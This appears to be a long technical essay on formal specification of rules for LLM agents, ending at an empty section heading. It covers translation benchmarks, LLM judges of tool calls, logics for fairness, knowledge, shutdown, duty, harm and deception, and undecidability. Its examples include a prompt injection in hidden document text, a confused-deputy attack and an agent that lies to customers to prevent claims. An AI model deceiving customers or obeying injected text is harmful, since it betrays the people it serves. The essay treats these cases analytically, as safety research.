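*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports an often-repeated finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations by language models have the right meaning on one planning benchmark. The numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and not into temporal logic. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the English description. A planner would have solved most of the mismatched problems without anything to show that they were wrong. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after extra training on the task.

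Many of these errors had little to do with meaning. The models often declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The models also date from 2024, so we can infer little from the figures about how well a current model would translate Rule 3.

Later benchmarks show more clearly where translation fails. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the task into three steps. Take a warehouse robot that must always be delivering "the long chair" to the loading dock or waiting:

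1. *Lifting* finds the phrases that describe atoms and replaces them with placeholders, which gives "always p₁ or p₂".
2. *Translation* turns this into G(p₁ ∨ p₂).
3. *Grounding* matches each placeholder with an atom of the actual system, here deliver(bench, loading_dock) and idle.

Given correctly lifted sentences, the best system translated all of them correctly. On the whole task, it succeeded on only 46% to 60% of sentences, mainly because of errors in grounding. In the warehouse, the best method found the right atom for only 34% of the phrases.

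Even these results may be too favorable. The sentences came from only 43 templates, so a perfect score on the middle step is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar formulas. The start-to-finish scores also almost exactly match the share of formulas that accepted one good example trace and rejected one bad one. No method grounded every atom correctly in more than 13% of warehouse sentences, yet 46% of the formulas passed this trace test, so many apparently passed with at least one wrong atom.

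In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested the translation step on a much wider range of formulas. They used 1,475 formulas, most of them randomly generated. They used fixed rules to describe each formula in English, then had three language models paraphrase the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% of the sentences correctly, and GPT-5.5 translated 63% to 67%. Accuracy fell as formulas became longer and more deeply nested. On the older benchmark's templates, the two models scored between 69% and 76%.

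Random formulas can be much stranger than a company's rules, so these scores probably understate how well the models would translate Rule 1. Some of the English paraphrases also lowered the scores. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and ended up rewriting 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

Real requirements pose a different difficulty because they often leave the timing implicit. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of the wrong formulas required an output to be set at the moment the system entered a mode, which the requirement didn't demand. The tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required formulas to use the atoms of a given system. After seeing five examples, GPT-4o wrote well-formed formulas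 for 78.2% of the requirements, but only 14.7% had the right meaning. Its most common mistake was to use atoms that the system didn't have. GPT-4o is an old model, but a current one also has to be told which atoms exist.

### Letting the author check the formula

The person who knows what a rule means often can't read LTL. FRET accepts only restricted English, so it doesn't have to translate free-form text. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the finished formula back into English, and ask the user to confirm it before their system builds a controller. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses, and discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline.

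A model's explanation of a formula can repeat the model's misunderstanding, so translating the formula into sentences by fixed rules is safer. But the sentences can be clumsy, and the user still has to notice the mistake. Example traces may make the mistake easier to see. The wrong formula for Rule 3 allows the trace {transfer}, in which the agent pays without any approval. An employee who has never seen a temporal operator can tell that this should be forbidden.

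### Atoms with belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An LTL atom is either true or false, so a labeler that is only 60% sure has to round its answer. *Subjective LTL*, which Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, proposed in 2026, gives each atom three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If *r* observations support the atom and *s* contradict it, then

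- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a common choice that determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks. A fourth number, the base rate, states how likely the atom is before there is any evidence. The estimated probability of the atom is its belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. Suppose the payments agent collects evidence on whether an account belongs to the customer, with a base rate of 0.5:

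| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 for, 0 against | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 49 for, 49 against | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

A single probability can't distinguish the first row from the last. The agent should look for evidence in the first case, but in the last it already has plenty of conflicting evidence, so a person should probably investigate.

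The temporal operators combine evidence from successive steps, and the engineer sets the thresholds for a verdict. A monitor might accept "the account belongs to the customer" as true once belief reaches 0.75 and uncertainty is at most 0.25. With stricter thresholds, the monitor makes fewer mistakes but takes longer to reach a verdict.

This suits facts that persist, such as who owns an account, better than it suits Rule 1. If the monitor adds up the evidence, 99 steps that support "no transfer under alarm" and one that contradicts it give a disbelief of about 0.01, so the monitor may never report the violation. Herd and colleagues let the engineer choose how to combine evidence and point out that this choice changes what a formula means. Their language also has no "until" operator yet, and they demonstrate it only on a simple example.

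### Leaving the rule in English

A company can also skip the formula and have a language model judge each action against a rule in plain English. Google was offering a preview of such a system, called semantic governance policies, in November 2026. When an agent's model proposes a tool call, the system intercepts the call and sends it to the judge with the conversation, the available tools and the company's rules. The judge either allows the call or denies it and gives a reason. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* says that the system doesn't translate the rules into a policy language.

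The main advantage is that rules aren't limited to a predefined set of atoms. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a rule that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release, however urgent the request or senior the person asking. The judge allowed an email to the company's controller and denied one to an outside investor. By default, the judge also checks each call against what the user asked for. When hidden text in a document told the agent to delete draft forecasts, the judge blocked the deletion because the user hadn't requested it, without anyone having to foresee that attack and define an atom for it.

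But these are Google's own examples, and they don't show how often the judge is wrong. A company could also enter Rule 8, "do not harm or deceive the customer", word for word, but the judge would have to decide what counts as harm. Google Cloud's *Best practices* warns against words such as "reasonable" and "expensive" and recommends exact limits that use a tool's parameter names. The rules that work best in English are therefore often ones that Cedar could enforce exactly, such as a maximum refund of $80.

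Leaving rules in English also gives up most of what the logics provide. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, acknowledges that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, so a test run can't prove that the judge will deny the same call next time. The system doesn't check streamed responses. It also has no solver to find conflicts between rules. Google Cloud tells rule writers to avoid contradictions themselves, such as between the dollar limits for an agent and for one of its tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* makes the same criticism of Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a list of principles in English. Two principles may conflict, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them.

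A judge also has to decide what counts as evidence. In one of Google's examples, a marketing campaign needs a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation documents an approval. But any user could type that sentence. The Dogwood policy for Rule 3 instead requires a response from the approval tool, which a user can't create by claiming to have permission. A judge that reads the whole conversation is also poorly suited to rules about order and running totals, given how judges performed in tests by Alamdari and colleagues.

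Google recommends testing the policies without enforcing them first, and using them alongside other controls. A company can also combine the two approaches within one rule. The rule about quarterly results could become

G(email ∧ results ∧ ¬released → internal)

A program can set *email* from the name of the tool, *released* from the date and *internal* from the recipient's address. Only the fourth atom, *results*, which means that the message contains quarterly results, needs a language model. An appeal to urgency or seniority can then affect the verdict only by changing how the model labels *results*. The company can measure how often the model is wrong by testing it on a sample of emails that employees have already classified.

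## Can logic state fairness, knowledge, duty, harm and deception?

Even a perfect labeler can't tell from one trace whether the agent followed Rule 7. The log of a French customer's request records what the agent decided, but not what it would have decided for a German customer with the same file.

### Fairness compares two runs

So far, a rule has been a set of allowed traces, and a system follows the rule if all its traces are in the set. No such set can express Rule 7. Suppose each run handles one application, and a French and a German applicant have otherwise identical files. An agent that grants every application follows Rule 7, and so does an agent that denies every application, so the set must contain both a grant and a denial for each applicant. But then the set also allows an agent that grants the French application and denies the German one, which breaks Rule 7.

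*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) solves this by using sets of sets of traces, called *hyperproperties*. Each set of traces in a hyperproperty is the complete behavior of one allowed system. Rule 7 can then allow the agent that always grants and the agent that always denies, but exclude the one that treats the two applicants differently. A requirement that the average response time across all runs be under a second is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

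HyperLTL, a logic that Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. Rule 7 becomes

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ((file₁ ↔ file₂) → (F grant₁ ↔ F grant₂))

where file₁ and grant₁ refer to trace π₁, and *file* stands for every atom in the application except nationality. The formula adapts a security rule called observational determinism, which prevents a program's public output from depending on its secrets. CTL's A and E also range over runs, but even CTL\* can refer to only one run at a time, so it can't compare two.

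Two finished logs can show that the agent violates Rule 7. The company can produce them by running the agent twice on the same customer's file, changing only the nationality, rather than waiting for two matching customers.

The formula leaves no room for chance, however. An agent built on a language model may grant an application on one run and deny the same application on the next. That violates the formula even if the agent ignores nationality. A weaker version tolerates randomness:

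∀π₁ ∃π₂ ((file₁ ↔ file₂) ∧ ¬(french₁ ↔ french₂) ∧ (F grant₁ ↔ F grant₂))

One fairness formula requires that whatever decision a French or German applicant receives, an otherwise identical applicant from the other country could receive it too. But an agent that grants 99% of French applications and 1% of German ones satisfies this formula. To compare the rates, the logic needs a probabilistic extension of the kind that Finkbeiner (2025) mentions in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*.

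The weaker version is also odd because an agent can violate it just by losing some of its possible runs. Suppose an update stops the agent from ever denying French applicants and changes nothing else. Every remaining run was possible before the update, but the German denials no longer have a French counterpart. Clarkson and Schneider point out that removing runs can never make a system violate a rule about single traces.

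The order of the quantifiers determines how hard these formulas are to analyze. Finkbeiner's survey gives the worst-case results:

| Quantifiers | Satisfiability | Model checking, by size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| only ∀ or only ∃ | PSPACE-complete, as for LTL | polynomial time |
| ∃ followed by ∀ | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ∀ followed by ∃ | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| more alternations | undecidable | one more exponential for each |

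*Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) proves the undecidability using Post's correspondence problem. Each tile in a given set has one word on top and another below, and the problem is to decide whether some row of tiles spells the same text on both lines. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles. A formula with ∀ followed by ∃ can require that for every run spelling out a row of tiles, another run spells out the same row without its first tile.

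According to *The Keys to Decidable HyperLTL Satisfiability* (2019), the decidable quantifier patterns "barely exceed the realm of LTL". They do include ∃∀, which is enough to decide whether one formula with only ∀ implies another. The company can therefore check whether its own version of Rule 7 implies a regulator's, if both use only ∀.

Model checking the strict version of Rule 7 takes fairly little computation. The checker runs two copies of the model side by side, so a model with 1,000 states becomes one with 1,000,000 pairs. For the weaker version, the checker must find a partner for every run, which may take exponential time.

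### What the agent knows

Suppose the company also requires the agent to know who the customer is before paying. *Epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, writes K A for "the agent knows A". By its standard definition, the agent knows A at some moment if A is true at every moment of every possible run that the agent can't distinguish from the present one. The rule becomes

G(transfer → ∃c K customer(c))

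With the quantifier inside, K ∃c customer(c) would mean only that the agent knows it is dealing with some customer.

Suppose Ben gives the agent his name and postal code. In another possible run, a fraudster gives the same details and the agent receives exactly the same messages. The agent therefore doesn't know that it is talking to Ben, even though it is. It then texts a code to Ben's phone and gets the right code back. The agent now knows that the customer is Ben, unless the engineers have included a run in the model where a fraudster has Ben's phone.

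A log alone therefore can't show whether the agent kept this rule. An engineer also has to supply a model of all possible runs and say which ones the agent can tell apart. For a language-model agent, a natural choice is to treat two situations as the same if the agent's input text is the same in both. The agent can then lose knowledge when old messages drop out of its input.

The definition also leaves out the effort of reasoning. If the text lists 300 payments, the agent "knows" their total even if it never adds them up, because the total is the same in every run the agent can't distinguish from this one. K describes what information the agent has, which the agent may still ignore.

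Knowledge, like fairness, depends on other runs. Clarkson and colleagues explain that HyperCTL\*, the branching-time counterpart of HyperLTL, can express everything that temporal logics of knowledge can. HyperLTL can't express all of it, though it can express some rules that those logics can't.

### Whether the operator can stop the agent

The CTL formula for shutdown, AG EF off, doesn't specify who chooses the run. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, does specify this. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ X off means that the operator has a strategy that turns the agent off at the next step, whatever everyone else does. "The operator can always stop the agent, whatever it does" becomes

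AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ X off

where AG covers every reachable state, as in CTL. If the stop button only sends the agent a request, the formula is false. If the button cuts the power, it is true.

Model checking for ATL takes polynomial time if everyone can see the whole state, but that assumption can make the answer too optimistic. Suppose the agent stops only if the operator enters a four-digit code that changes at every step. At each step some code works, so the formula saying that the operator can stop the agent is true, even if the operator can't see the code and can only guess. Under *imperfect information*, a strategy must prescribe the same action in situations that look the same to the operator, so the formula becomes false.

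With this correction, no algorithm can check all such formulas if players may use everything they have observed so far, as *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves by simulating Turing machines. The difficulty arises when people must act as a team but see different things, for example when two operators have to confirm a shutdown together from different dashboards. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable again for *hierarchical* observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. The company could arrange this by including the junior operator's dashboard in the senior operator's. Other researchers assume that players have no memory, which leaves only finitely many strategies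 to check.

### Duties that follow a broken duty

A company also needs rules for what its agent should do after breaking a rule, such as "If you pay the wrong account, tell the customer." *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, writes O A for "it ought to be that A". In its standard version, O A is true exactly when A is true in every ideal world. It also assumes that there is at least one ideal world, so A and ¬A can't both be obligatory.

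In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that this logic mishandles. Let *g* mean that Jones goes to help his neighbors and *t* that he tells them he is coming:

1. Jones ought to go: O g
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O ¬t
4. He doesn't go: ¬g

These sentences are consistent in English, but not in the logic. Lines 1 and 2 imply that Jones goes and tells them in every ideal world, so O t is true. Lines 3 and 4 imply O ¬t, which contradicts O t.

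Rewriting line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) removes the contradiction but makes the line redundant, because O g already implies it. Jones goes in every ideal world, so O g also implies that it ought to be the case that if Jones doesn't go, he burns down his neighbors' house.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes many repairs. One of the most popular makes obligation conditional from the start. O(B | A) means that B is true in the best worlds where A is true. Suppose the best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells his neighbors, the next best are those where he stays home and says nothing, and all others are worse. Then O g, O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) are all true, and they remain consistent when Jones stays home. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also uses a two-place obligation to make the four sentences consistent.

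It is still unclear when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. If Jones has decided to stay home but could still go, he ought to go and tell his neighbors. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Judith DeCew argues that the condition must be settled, not merely true, before the second duty applies. Otherwise, Jones could escape his first duty by planning to break it.

LTL does not need O if the company keeps G ¬wrong and G(wrong → F report) as separate rules. After a wrong payment, one monitor reports a violation and the other checks whether the agent tells the customer. Joining the rules with "and" makes the second redundant, because every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. After a wrong payment, the joint formula is false whatever the agent does, so a controller built from it need not report anything. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) also treats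 duties as constraints, and avoids Chisholm's paradox by letting some constraints give way.

### What counts as harm

Suppose a customer named Mia asks whether her $400 refund has gone out. It hasn't, but the agent says it has, so she doesn't file a claim before the deadline and loses the money.

To decide whether the message harmed her, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *causal model*, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. Here, Mia files a claim unless the agent says the money has gone out, and she gets $400 if she files a claim. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, say 1 for getting the refund and 0 for losing it. The model also has a *default utility*, which sets how well off she could expect to be. An action harms her if two conditions hold:

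- The outcome is worse than the default.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Mia was owed the refund, so the default is 1 and the first condition holds. If we change the message to the truth, she gets $400 under the equations, so the second condition holds too.

The default separates harm from a failure to help. If the agent declines to give Mia a $20 goodwill credit, it leaves her worse off than she could have been, but it harms her only if the default includes the credit. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The causal model is the same everywhere, but this harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, and doesn't in much of Europe.

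Now suppose a thief has Mia's password and would have stolen the refund as soon as it arrived. Mia would have lost the money even if the agent had told the truth, so by a simple test of whether she would have been better off, the agent did not harm her. Beckers and colleagues let the analyst change the action while keeping other variables at their actual values. The thief actually stole nothing. If that stays fixed, Mia would have had the $400 if the agent had told the truth, so the message caused the loss.

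The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence, injuring its driver but preventing a worse crash. This is harm, but not *strict harm* if the only alternative was the crash. The driver claims he could have avoided both if the car had warned him. If he is right and the model includes a warning as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

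Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm an action does compared with a default action. For each possible case, they calculate how much better off the person would have been under the default, count zero if the person would have been no better off, and take the average. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

| Treatment | Effect | Survival | Harm compared with no treatment |
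|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cures 60%, does nothing for the rest | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | cures 80%, kills the rest | 80% | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Survival statistics are the same for both treatments. Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on the situation, the action and the outcome will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The reward functions in the section on probabilities are objectives of this kind.

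Beckers and colleagues object that an agent taking the default action can never do harm by Richens's measure. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction would be judged to have done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers's definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that computing harm is intractable in general, but expect practical models to be small.

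In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use a hypothetical choice of tuberculosis treatments to raise a different problem. Strong antibiotics do better than leaving patients untreated for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet leaving patients untreated does better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who always switches to whichever option helps at least as many patients as it harms would go in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce circles, but that comparison can't distinguish Richens's two treatments either. The circle depends on changing the baseline with each comparison. If the baseline is always leaving patients untreated, Richens's measure gives each option a single number, so the options can be ranked without a circle.

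Some researchers already build on these definitions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a causal model with a default utility as an appealing starting point for safety specifications. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) takes an expert's unaided judgment as the default and keeps the average harm from a decision aid below a limit the user sets.

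### What counts as deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception with a causal model of a game between two parties. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the agent deceives Mia about a claim if three conditions hold:

- The agent intentionally causes her decision.
- She falsely believes the claim.
- The agent doesn't believe it.

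Belief and intention are defined by behavior. Mia believes the refund has gone out if she acts as she would after seeing proof that it had, and would act differently after seeing proof that it hadn't. The agent intends her not to file a claim if it would have been willing to tell her the truth in a case where she was guaranteed not to file.

Suppose the agent's only goal is to keep the number of claims low, and it says "The refund has gone out" whether or not this is true. Mia acts on the message, so she has a false belief. If she were certain not to file, honesty would serve the agent's goal equally well, so it intends her decision. Its behavior doesn't depend on whether the refund has gone out, so by this definition it doesn't believe the claim. All three conditions hold. Small changes to the case separate deception from harm:

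| Case | Harm | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the false answer to prevent a claim | yes | yes |
| An honest agent repeats an error in the database | yes | no |
| The agent gives the false answer, but the refund arrives the next day | no | yes |

Other definitions of deception use different criteria. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to have an accurate representation of the truth, which would exclude an agent that says "The refund has gone out" without checking. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent, only that the system causes false beliefs that lead to outcomes in line with its objectives. This is easier to observe than intent, but the definition could count the database error as deception if the honest agent is also rewarded for fewer claims.

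None of the inputs to these definitions can be read off a log of tool calls:

| Definition | What an engineer must supply |
|---|---|
| Harm, Beckers and colleagues | a causal model, the agent's alternatives, a utility for each outcome and a default utility |
| Harm, Richens and colleagues | a causal model with probabilities, a utility for each outcome and a default action |
| Deception, Ward and colleagues | a causal model of both parties' information, choices and goals, and an alternative policy for comparison |

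In a small game, a program can check exactly whether a policy meets the definition of deception. Sahbane and colleagues used this check during training to reject deceptive policies, and their agent learned the best honest policy in both test games. Another method, which trained the agent as if it couldn't influence the other player, failed in the game where the agent had to communicate to achieve anything. The check goes through every possible situation, so it may not be feasible for larger games.

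Even the condition about belief is hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a role to play.

Intent is no easier to establish. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of its runs look like a crime followed by a lie, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found behavior that looked deceptive without the supposed mechanism behind it, but also evidence that what the recipient knows can affect whether a model prefers a deceptive answer.

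One of Shkolnikov's tests compares false statements that benefit the system with false statements that don't. The payments company could count how often its agent wrongly says that a refund has gone out, which prevents a claim, and how often it wrongly says that one hasn't. If the agent makes both mistakes equally often, it is probably just unreliable. If it mostly makes the one that prevents claims, the company has some evidence of deception, though a database that often marks refunds as sent before they are would produce the same pattern.

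## What can no specification language do for an open-ended agent?

Most of the limits so far were specific to one language, and a richer language removed them. Two limits remain in every language. A rule can refer only to what its atoms record, and no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will break a given rule. Both limits matter most for an *open-ended* agent, whose tools and tasks nobody can list in advance.

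### Actions that no atom records

Suppose the company gives its payments agent a new tool that issues prepaid cards, but keeps the five atoms *alarm*, *lookup*, *approved*, *transfer* and *email*. While the alarm is on, the agent could wait for a step or issue a $4,000 card to a fraudster. The valuation is {alarm} in both cases, so the formula for Rule 1 allows both.

This example applies to every language built on the same atoms, whereas the earlier ones each showed the limits of a single language. LTL, PCTL and HyperLTL can't distinguish two agents if the only difference is that one issues cards where the other waits, because both produce the same valuations with the same probabilities. MFOTL has tables instead of atoms, but without a table for cards it can't distinguish them either.

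The card also needs no approval under Rule 3 and doesn't count toward the $5,000 in Rule 5. Once someone notices the gap, a new atom closes it for Rule 1:

G ¬(alarm ∧ (transfer ∨ card))

A specification can have gaps for old tools too. The valuation {alarm, email} is the same whether the agent emails a receipt or emails a colleague in another office to ask them to make the payment by hand. An update to the lookup tool might cause each lookup to release pending payments, and the log would look the same as before. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, an essay about a specification language for concurrent systems, Wayne (2026) points out that engineers need a property before they can verify it. They can't write a property about a side effect they haven't thought of.

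### Allowing only what is on a list

A company can deal with unknown tools by listing the permitted ones and blocking the rest. This is called *deny by default*. Let *call* be true whenever the agent calls any tool, and *request* when it asks for an approval. If the agent makes at most one call per step, the rule is

G(call → lookup ∨ request ∨ transfer ∨ email)

Issuing a card makes *call* true and the other four atoms false, so the rule forbids it, although no atom mentions cards. The same formula covers tools that don't exist yet. Cedar also denies anything that no policy permits. If someone forgets to write a rule for a new tool, the call is blocked, so a payment can't go through unnoticed.

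The list can block only calls that pass through the program that checks it, and it doesn't control how the agent uses a permitted tool. A fraudster could email the agent and persuade it to make a transfer, which is on the list. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a security design for the environment in which an AI develops. The design accepts only confirmed evidence and treats "unknown" and "contradictory" as reasons to refuse. An exhaustive search of a limited model still found a confused-deputy gap for tool calls, which Drechsler and Plump closed by adding a requirement about provenance, meaning where something came from.

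Deny by default also blocks harmless actions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the list covers 98% of the calls that tasks require, and each task needs 20 calls. If the missing calls are spread independently, the agent can finish only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of its tasks. Researchers don't seem to have measured this loss separately for real agents. The company can reduce it by permitting a general tool such as a web browser, but then a single entry on the list covers countless actions that nobody has examined. At the other extreme, the company could isolate the agent completely, but *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) notes that isolating a superintelligent AI could mean giving up its enormous potential benefits.

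### Rice's theorem

Even with the right atoms, it may be impossible to tell in advance whether an agent will follow a rule. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

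"This agent never transfers money while the alarm is on" is such a property. To see why no algorithm can decide it, take any Turing machine T and build an agent that only simulates T unless T stops, in which case it transfers $1 the next time the alarm is on. This agent can break Rule 1 exactly when T stops. An algorithm that could check every agent for Rule 1 would therefore determine which Turing machines stop, and no algorithm can do that (see the section on objects).

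Rule 1 is about as simple as a rule can be, so a simpler specification language wouldn't help. The difficulty comes from the programs. Model checking avoids it by using a model with finitely many states. A real computer also has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a single megabit of memory allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 301,030 digits.

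Rice's theorem is about an algorithm that has to be right about every agent, but an engineer may have only one agent to check. For example, an agent that has no way to move money clearly keeps Rule 1. Engineers can also make the proof easier by putting a language model, however unpredictable, behind a small program that alone holds the bank password and refuses transfers while the alarm is on. If the alarm can't come on between the check and the payment, Rule 1 holds, and the proof only has to cover the small program.

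A monitor can also enforce Rule 1 without knowing whether T stops, because it only has to block the transfer when the agent requests it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, presents a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and uses it to support continuous monitoring and updating.

A company could also accept only agents that come with a proof of safety. It would then reject some safe agents because nobody has found a proof for them, much as a deny-by-default list blocks some harmless calls.

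### What undecidability shows about AI

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) use the same construction with harm to humans in place of a transfer. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Their proof shows that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. They conclude that a superintelligence cannot be contained, because it could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world.

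The argument can apply to a single agent, but only if the agent runs whatever program it receives and can act directly on the result. The proof assumes that the machine has an instruction that harms humans. Suppose the payments agent runs any script a customer sends. If scripts can contact the bank directly, no algorithm can tell for every script whether it will transfer money under alarm. But if every payment has to go through the small program with the password, no script can transfer money under alarm. This enforces the rule, but it may also block some harmless payments, so it doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment.

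A program can be formally verified even if it is written in a language that can express any program. C is such a language, and engineers have proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does exactly what its specification says for every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites this as one of many such results. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language that can express any program and would take in the state of the whole world. The second reason is more serious, but it is mainly about whether anyone can model the world, which computability theory doesn't settle.

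One of their own examples has since shown that a particular case can be solved even when no general method exists. A *busy beaver* is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all machines with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, and in 2016 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that the existing record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver.

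Melo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Rice's theorem. They stress that the theorem rules out a test that works for an *arbitrary* AI, and argue that developers should build AI systems from components with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties. In one of their designs, a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy answer. They acknowledge that dummy answers can make the system less accurate and that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For Rule 8, the judge would have to recognize harm and deception.

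They also want every AI to have a guaranteed stopping point, because they argue that this makes its other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a maximum length, since a program could in principle try them all, but it can fail without that limit. For example, an agent could read a number *n* in a request, simulate T for *n* steps, and transfer money under alarm only if T has stopped by then. The agent finishes every request, but whether it can ever break Rule 1 still depends on whether T stops. A stopping point isn't always necessary for safety either, since the program that guards the bank password enforces Rule 1 even if the agent runs forever.

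### The case for guaranteed safe AI

If developers can build systems together with their proofs, they might do so for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that they supply a specification, a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The specification could bound a probability. Ammann's example in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, is an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

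The world model can leave out details that don't affect the specification, and it can allow events that can't happen in reality. For Rule 1, engineers don't need to know what sets off the fraud alarm, because they can use a model in which the alarm may turn on or off at any step. If the agent follows the rule in that model, it also follows it in reality, where the alarm changes less freely. But a model that allows too many impossible events may make the verifier reject safe designs.

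Supporters argue that tests are not enough, because an attacker can search for inputs that the testers never tried. *Provably Safe AI*, a conference talk, goes further and proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, as with drugs. The talk also describes a way to prove properties of what a neural network has learned. In what the speaker calls a toy example, a program studied a network that could add numbers and wrote the algorithm it found as Python code. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly.

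The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas described here, a programme also called Safeguarded AI. It first aimed to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its plan to develop specialized AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million will go to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software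 and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents.

Neither change followed a failed attempt to model the world, so they are weak evidence about whether the original technical plan could work. They do show that the political part of the plan depended on an agreement that the programme no longer expects to be reached in time.

### Can anyone supply the model and the specification?

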